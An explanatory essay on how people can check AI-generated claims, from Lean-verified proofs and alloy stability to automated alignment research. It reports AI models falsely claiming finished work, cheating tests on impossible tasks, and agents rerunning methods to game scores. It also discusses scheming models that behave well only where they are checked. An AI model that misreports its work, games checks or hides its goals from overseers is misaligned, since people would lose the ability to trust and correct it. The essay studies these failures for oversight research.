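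Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had been checked in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts have no good way to tell whether a proof they can't follow is correct unless it has been checked in Lean.

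The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. That doesn't settle whether the result is wrong, because nobody has measured how often the model is right about proofs like these, and it may tend to label any sudden solution to a famous problem false.

Epoch AI's list of Erdős problems gives some support for the release. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's release with solving many of them at once. This suggests that the unreleased model is much more capable than Astra, which had a $300 budget, or that OpenAI put much more effort into it. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without a full record of attempts on the problems.

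Some later claims can't yet be judged right or wrong. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

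### When nobody counts the failures

In August 2026, before the large release, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said an early version of Astra had found all ten results and then written a Lean proof of each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. The announcement could therefore have come from a model that solved ten problems out of 12 or one that solved ten out of 4,000. The Lean proofs are good evidence that the ten theorems are true, but not of how the model would do on a new problem from the metallurgist.

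OpenAI's October release was more informative because it included the number of problems attempted. Sutherland argues that the company should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Unlike a total, these would show whether it fails mostly in certain subjects or on certain kinds of question.

Uncounted failures also make it harder to know how far to trust a result that has passed an imperfect check. As with the confidence cutoffs for co-folding models, a result that passes is less likely to be right when fewer of the results checked are right. Suppose Astra had written an ordinary proof for each of the 68 Erdős conjectures, with two right and 66 wrong, and referees caught 95% of the wrong ones. The referees would have accepted the two right proofs and, on average, about three wrong ones.

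If an announcement omits the number of attempts, readers can't know how many wrong proofs the referees had to catch. This matters most for difficult problems, where wrong proofs greatly outnumber right ones. Lean removes most of the difficulty of catching them, because it accepts practically no wrong proofs of the formal statement, however many the model submits. A mathematician can therefore use a model that is nearly always wrong, as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim and somebody pays for the failed attempts.

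### Claims that depend on the physical world

Metallurgists have no equivalent of Lean. Even with a complete list of competing phases, a program can only compare the energies it is given, and those come from measurements or approximate calculations. If they come from an interatomic potential that makes materials seem too soft, the program can compare them correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

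The only real test is to make the alloy and examine it. Each test takes time and materials, and a single test may not be conclusive, because an alloy that looks stable after a week in the furnace may only be changing very slowly. A laboratory that can test 20 alloys therefore can't discard any number of failed proposals with almost no effort, as Comparator can with proofs. It needs the model to be right reasonably often, or at least to rank its proposals well.

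A program can check some parts of an empirical study, such as whether the code runs or a table adds up. It can't determine whether the experiment measured the right thing, the comparison was fair, or the conclusion follows from the data. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* makes a similar point about mathematics, where independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result. Those judgements make up a larger share of the work in an experimental science.

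### False reports of completed work

AI systems also make claims about their own work, such as "I ran the simulation and it converged" or "all tests pass". These claims are usually easy to check, but people often delegate the work because they don't want to check it.

Developers test for false reports by giving a model a task that nobody can complete, so that any claim of success must be false. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about using AI for safety research, cites two results on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default.

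These figures don't show which model is more honest, because each company ran its own tests and the two measured different behaviours. A model might cheat on a test and admit it, or not cheat and still falsely report success. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released successors, so neither figure should be taken as a current rate.

It would also be wrong to conclude that 29% of GPT-5.5's reports of success are false, because most tasks aren't impossible. Suppose that a model completes every task within its ability and reports this truthfully. On a share u of tasks, which are beyond it, it falsely reports success 29% of the time. The share of its success reports that are false is then

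0.29u / (1 − u + 0.29u)

| Tasks beyond the model | Success reports that are false |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 54% |

A user who gives a model routine work might see very few false reports and come to trust it. If the user then gives it research problems that are mostly beyond its ability, more than half of its reports of success could be false, even though its behaviour on impossible tasks hasn't changed. The real increase may be larger, since Bowkis and colleagues say overselling and cheating seem to get worse as tasks get harder.

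The reward conditions that Bottman and Oblomkov studied offer one possible explanation. If a training program rewards "task complete" whenever the visible tests pass, a model that can't do the task is rewarded for cheating the tests but not for admitting that it can't do it. Neither developer's result shows that this is the cause.

In Epoch AI's test of the Erdős conjectures, the model worked in one isolated environment, and Comparator checked its proof in another that the model couldn't alter. This precaution would work for many other tasks. A metallurgist who asks a model to write simulation code could similarly keep some test cases private and run them on a separate machine. This would catch a model that had altered the visible tests or written code that passes only those. It would not reveal whether a simulation that passes every test leaves out something that matters in the real alloy.

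## Claims nobody can check yet

A metallurgist can find out whether an alloy is stable by making it and waiting, but an engineer who needs to know whether the same alloy will last 60 years inside a reactor has to choose a material now. The available evidence is indirect, such as tests at higher temperatures that speed up ageing. A model might predict the results of those tests perfectly and still be wrong about whether the alloy will last 60 years.

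Much of the discussion of such claims is about AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A developer wants to know whether a new model is safe before deploying it, but can't find out by letting the model try to cause serious harm. If AI systems do much of this research, people will have to decide how far to trust conclusions they can't test directly.

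### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong estimate.

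Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many are still easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, for example, though few could write down exactly what makes a picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

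It is unclear whether reinforcement learning on more kinds of checkable task will produce an ability that extends to uncheckable ones, as some people expect. The experiments on mathematics training don't support a general rule, since the gains carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others. Models already write well even though no program can check good writing, but people can judge it, and developers can train on those judgements directly. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains the models' success better than transfer from checkable tasks does.

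Physicists eventually gave up the aether because of new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this kind of correction, because a developer who trusts an over-optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Similarly, the engineer may not find out that the alloy doesn't last until the reactor cracks.

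Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Deciding how much a proxy reveals about the real question requires judgment. Work that looks well defined can also require judgment. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, set up the situations and interpret what the model does.

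### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to find than the errors people make on these tasks. One is that training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Pang and colleagues found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images.

Suppose a body of AI research contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 92 and miss 28. Training then removes 90 of the obvious errors. Reviewers now catch 11 and miss 19. The research has improved, but reviewers who assume they still catch errors at the old rate will think they have missed about three.

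Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model it is testing can see it, which reveals the purpose of the test. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully. Different agents may make the same errors because they have the same weights and training data. An argument for the safety of a very capable model might also depend on concepts that people can't follow, in which case no human reviewer could find an error in it.

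These are reasons to expect hidden errors, but they don't show how many there are. Current models do produce convincing errors, such as false proofs and false reports of completed work, but people caught those. AI reviewers could help with the volume of research, though they may miss the same mistakes as the researchers if both are built on the same model. AI research also wouldn't necessarily be less accurate than human research, because errors that are harder to find could be fewer in total, as in the example above. Still, the possibility of hidden errors is a reason not to assume research is accurate just because a review found no mistakes.

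### Ten studies with one flaw

Even if most studies are sound, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, and each had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion if the model was scheming. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten would be wrong about a scheming model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies depend on the same false assumption, which makes every one of them wrong. The probability that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than if their errors were independent. Each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all assume a particular theory of how models acquire their characters.

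Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and suppose the studies always clear a model that isn't. The table shows what the developer's estimate should be after every study has cleared the model.

| Studies | Independent errors | 5% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 4.8% |

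If the studies may share a flaw, the third makes little difference and the next seven make almost none. But one more study that doesn't depend on the assumption, with the same 10% error rate, would reduce the probability from 4.8% to about 0.5%. A developer, or an engineer with ten ageing tests that all use the same high temperature, would learn more from one test of a different kind than from many more of the same kind.

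In practice, nobody knows what the 5% should be. Some shared assumptions are obvious, such as two papers using the same method to examine a network's internal values. Biases shared by the agents or their human reviewers are harder to identify. Bowkis and colleagues also note that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both wrong or both right. Any two are independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time instead of 12.5%.

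A developer could ask an agent to pick a few decisive studies, which would leave fewer dependencies to work out. The conclusion would then depend on the agent's judgement about which studies matter, which is also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks can handle the dependencies that someone has thought to include.

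### Starting with what experiments can test

Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement improved, normal science by experiments and mathematics, and conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about the claim. Even relativity, a great conceptual breakthrough, counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions.

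Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and gives the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues as one example. He would automate this kind of work first because people have a good record of evaluating it. Developers could then use large amounts of automated experimental research to test and improve ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. He argues that this isn't circular, because developers may not need many conceptual advances to build an AI system that can make them, just as they may not need to do much physics to build one that can do physics.

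Carlsmith's goal is also more modest than checking a superintelligence's work, because the automated researchers need only match the best human experts. People already evaluate research at that level, but not only by reading it. An engineer trusts a colleague's report partly because the colleague has been careful before and is probably trying to get the answer right. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the report itself. People have less process-focused evidence about an AI system, so they may have to examine its output more thoroughly than a colleague's.

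One objection is that even normal science depends on conceptual work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter describes finding very different published figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters. Someone who trusted only measurements might conclude that the rate depends on context and method. The commenter believes that one of the measurements relied on a false assumption, which nobody would find without questioning the reasoning behind the measurement.

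Carlsmith accepts that scientists have to interpret their results, but notes that competing interpretations often lead to further predictions, which scientists can test. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often someone thinks of the right prediction. If automated researchers share a false assumption, they may run thousands of experiments that all rely on it. They could then build the error into the methods they develop for evaluating conceptual research.

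### Debate and decomposition

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. In decomposition, a person or model splits a hard question into easier ones, and people answer those. The engineer's question might become how fast cracks grow in the alloy, how radiation affects it, and whether a year at high temperature is equivalent to decades of normal use. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one model's argument depends on a false step, the other can point to it, and the judge may need to examine only that step.

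Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions of these methods are enough. Some of the smaller questions, such as the engineer's last one, still require difficult judgements. Alignment researchers face a similar question when they decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new model. Decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

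The parts are also hard to combine. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But safety evidence consists of probabilities, often with shared sources of error. A judge could estimate each probability correctly and still get the overall probability wrong, as in the example of the ten studies.

Carlsmith thinks that a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could split the work into small tasks and listen to AI systems debate the research. Expert physicists might also struggle to evaluate research far beyond their own.

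Both papers propose testing these methods on questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The non-experts use debate or decomposition, and the researchers compare their conclusions with the experts'. In another version, researchers insert mistakes into an argument and measure whether the method helps people find them. A method that fails these tests probably won't work on harder questions. One that passes has made up for the non-experts' lack of expertise, but it might not work on questions that experts can't judge either.

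### From easy questions to harder ones

Carlsmith also suggests studying how models generalise from questions that people can evaluate to questions that they can't. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Researchers could then train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on the first two levels will do well on the third. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model could defeat the test by behaving well only where people can check.

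Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran tests of this kind using 69 pairs of training and test sets. They trained reward models on data that is easy to judge to choose the better of two responses to an instruction, then tested them on different data. Their main model was based on LLaMA-30B, an early open language model from Meta.

Many of the results were encouraging. After training on Python programming problems, the model chose the better response to 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would score 50%. After training on easy visual puzzles, it got about 75% of much harder ones right.

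But Clymer and colleagues also designed tests to find out what the model had learned. When a prompt offered $100 for disobeying an instruction, the model often preferred the disobedient response. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones. It had apparently learned to judge responses by something other than whether they follow the instructions, though the two usually give the same result.

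One possible explanation is that the reward model favoured responses resembling ordinary internet text. Clymer and colleagues compared its choices with a simple rule that picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples but matched the correct answer on only 66%. A further check gave evidence against the model having learned this exact rule, and the cause remains uncertain.

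Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but not, on average, on the ones designed to expose such failures, so a developer who used only the ordinary tests would see steady progress. Small models may still be useful for studying the problem. Across the 69 tests, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model correlated with that of the 30-billion-parameter model at 0.74, and the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model did so at 0.95.

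Clymer and colleagues then chose 15 tests on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly and compared seven training methods on them. The best method was close to chance or worse on six. Because they chose the tests this way, the result doesn't estimate how often generalisation fails. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, with an RMS calibration error of 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.30 for the best method.

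These models are old, and a current one would probably not fall for an offer of $100. Underspecification is a more lasting problem, because success on harder questions doesn't show which rule a model learned. For the claims that matter most here, researchers may not know the right answer or which wrong rule to test for. Clymer and colleagues also caution that a model could do all of their tasks by imitating human judgement, so methods that work on those tasks might fail on tasks beyond human ability.

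Bowkis and colleagues describe a related problem with training. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Good designs are hard to recognise, so the developer instead trains the first model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model may become very good at predicting their results without learning to design a better test.

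### Repeating finished research

Researchers can also test a model on questions whose answers they know but the model doesn't. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, suggests removing the AI research of 2024 and 2025 from a model's training data and asking agents to make progress from there. If the agents reach many of the same results much faster than people did, this is evidence that they can manage long research projects. In Carlsmith's version, which also tests human oversight, physicists who don't know string theory well would use an AI system to reproduce recent results in the field that its developers had kept out of its training data.

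Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests, so the two sides agree on this. The tests can include fuzzy tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run next, and researchers can compare the model's choices with what later happened. First Proof used a related idea in mathematics.

The answers may still leak into the training data. Later papers, software and web pages can mention a result without naming the paper it came from, so removing the paper isn't enough. Leaving out everything written after a certain date is safer, but training a separate model for this is expensive. Researchers could use an older model whose training ended before the results appeared, but it will usually be weaker than the one they want to trust. The test question can also contain a hint. A model asked whether a particular treatment makes an alloy last longer can infer that somebody thought the treatment was worth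 studying.

Past questions may also be easier to judge than current ones. The test can include only questions that people have settled, which excludes many that turned out to be too difficult. The accepted answers may also be wrong. In 1880, a model would have scored well on such a test by saying that the aether exists.

Clymer expects these tests to be expensive and developers to run only a few. If agents succeed in ten out of ten independent tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that their failure rate on projects of that kind is below about 26%. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of projects, such as those whose results nobody can check.

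A successful test also shows what the agents can do, but Clymer treats whether they can be trusted as a separate question. He thinks handing over research is justified if the agents are more capable than the people they replace and at least as trustworthy, and he expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify. In the online discussion of his post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked how training could produce trustworthy arguments when people can't tell good ones from bad. Rewarding a model for arguments that people approve of would teach it to exploit their mistakes.

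Clymer replied with a scheme in which an AI system that faithfully imitates three months of a researcher's work would build and check one that imitates six months, and so on up to decades. Each system would have to check only a small extension of what it can already do. Going from three months to 32 years would take seven doublings. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance of preserving reliability, the whole chain would succeed about 70% of the time. Clymer hopes the systems would detect and repair damage along the way, but he agrees that errors might compound and that the scheme fails if the systems are only pretending to be safe.

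Another commenter objected that many short efforts can't generally replace one long one, and claimed that a research organisation called Ought had tried something similar years earlier without success. Clymer then said that the scheme was only an illustration. He expects developers to train mostly on tasks that are easy to check, then do some fine-tuning on tasks that are hard to check. During fine-tuning, agents would learn to imitate how people improve their views over time. This would help if people can recognise good reasoning more reliably than true conclusions. GENIES gives a reason for caution, since a model may learn something that only resembles good reasoning on the examples people can judge.

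### Automated researchers with measurable goals

The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides direct evidence about the first stage of Carlsmith's plan. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and learned from the scores.

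For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. If a model scores b before training and s afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean and gave a total of zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark while making another worse. The agents also never saw the test questions.

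The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to benchmarks hidden from the agents. For concealing uncertainty, the known benchmarks included measures of calibration and abstention, and the hidden one tested confidence on science questions. Some hidden tests differed more from the known ones than others did. The hidden test for deception was a separate benchmark, but the one for power-seeking used other games from the same collection.

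Chen and colleagues also ran an audit in which one AI system held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The methods also worked on larger models, including one 4.5 times larger for deception. These are useful tests of generalisation because the agents had not been trying to improve results on either the audit or the larger models. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their results did not generalise, which supports using several measures.

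All of these measures were checkable to some extent. Some benchmarks compared answers with a key, and others had a language model grade the responses. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted the conversations and scored them, so the results depend on its judgement. A person could still read the transcripts. Nobody measured whether the models would behave well in real use, or after extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

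The study also shows how checks can miss a problem. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check, but a fall in all ten is hard to explain by chance.

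The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with normally distributed random errors, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the agents' and people's results as directly comparable.

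The agents sometimes tried to exploit this randomness. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of these an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have missed some for the same reasons that the agents considered them acceptable.

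In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is closer to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which a weaker system helps make a stronger one safe. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. A high score could mean that the model had become safer in general or only in the kinds of conversation that the audit covers.
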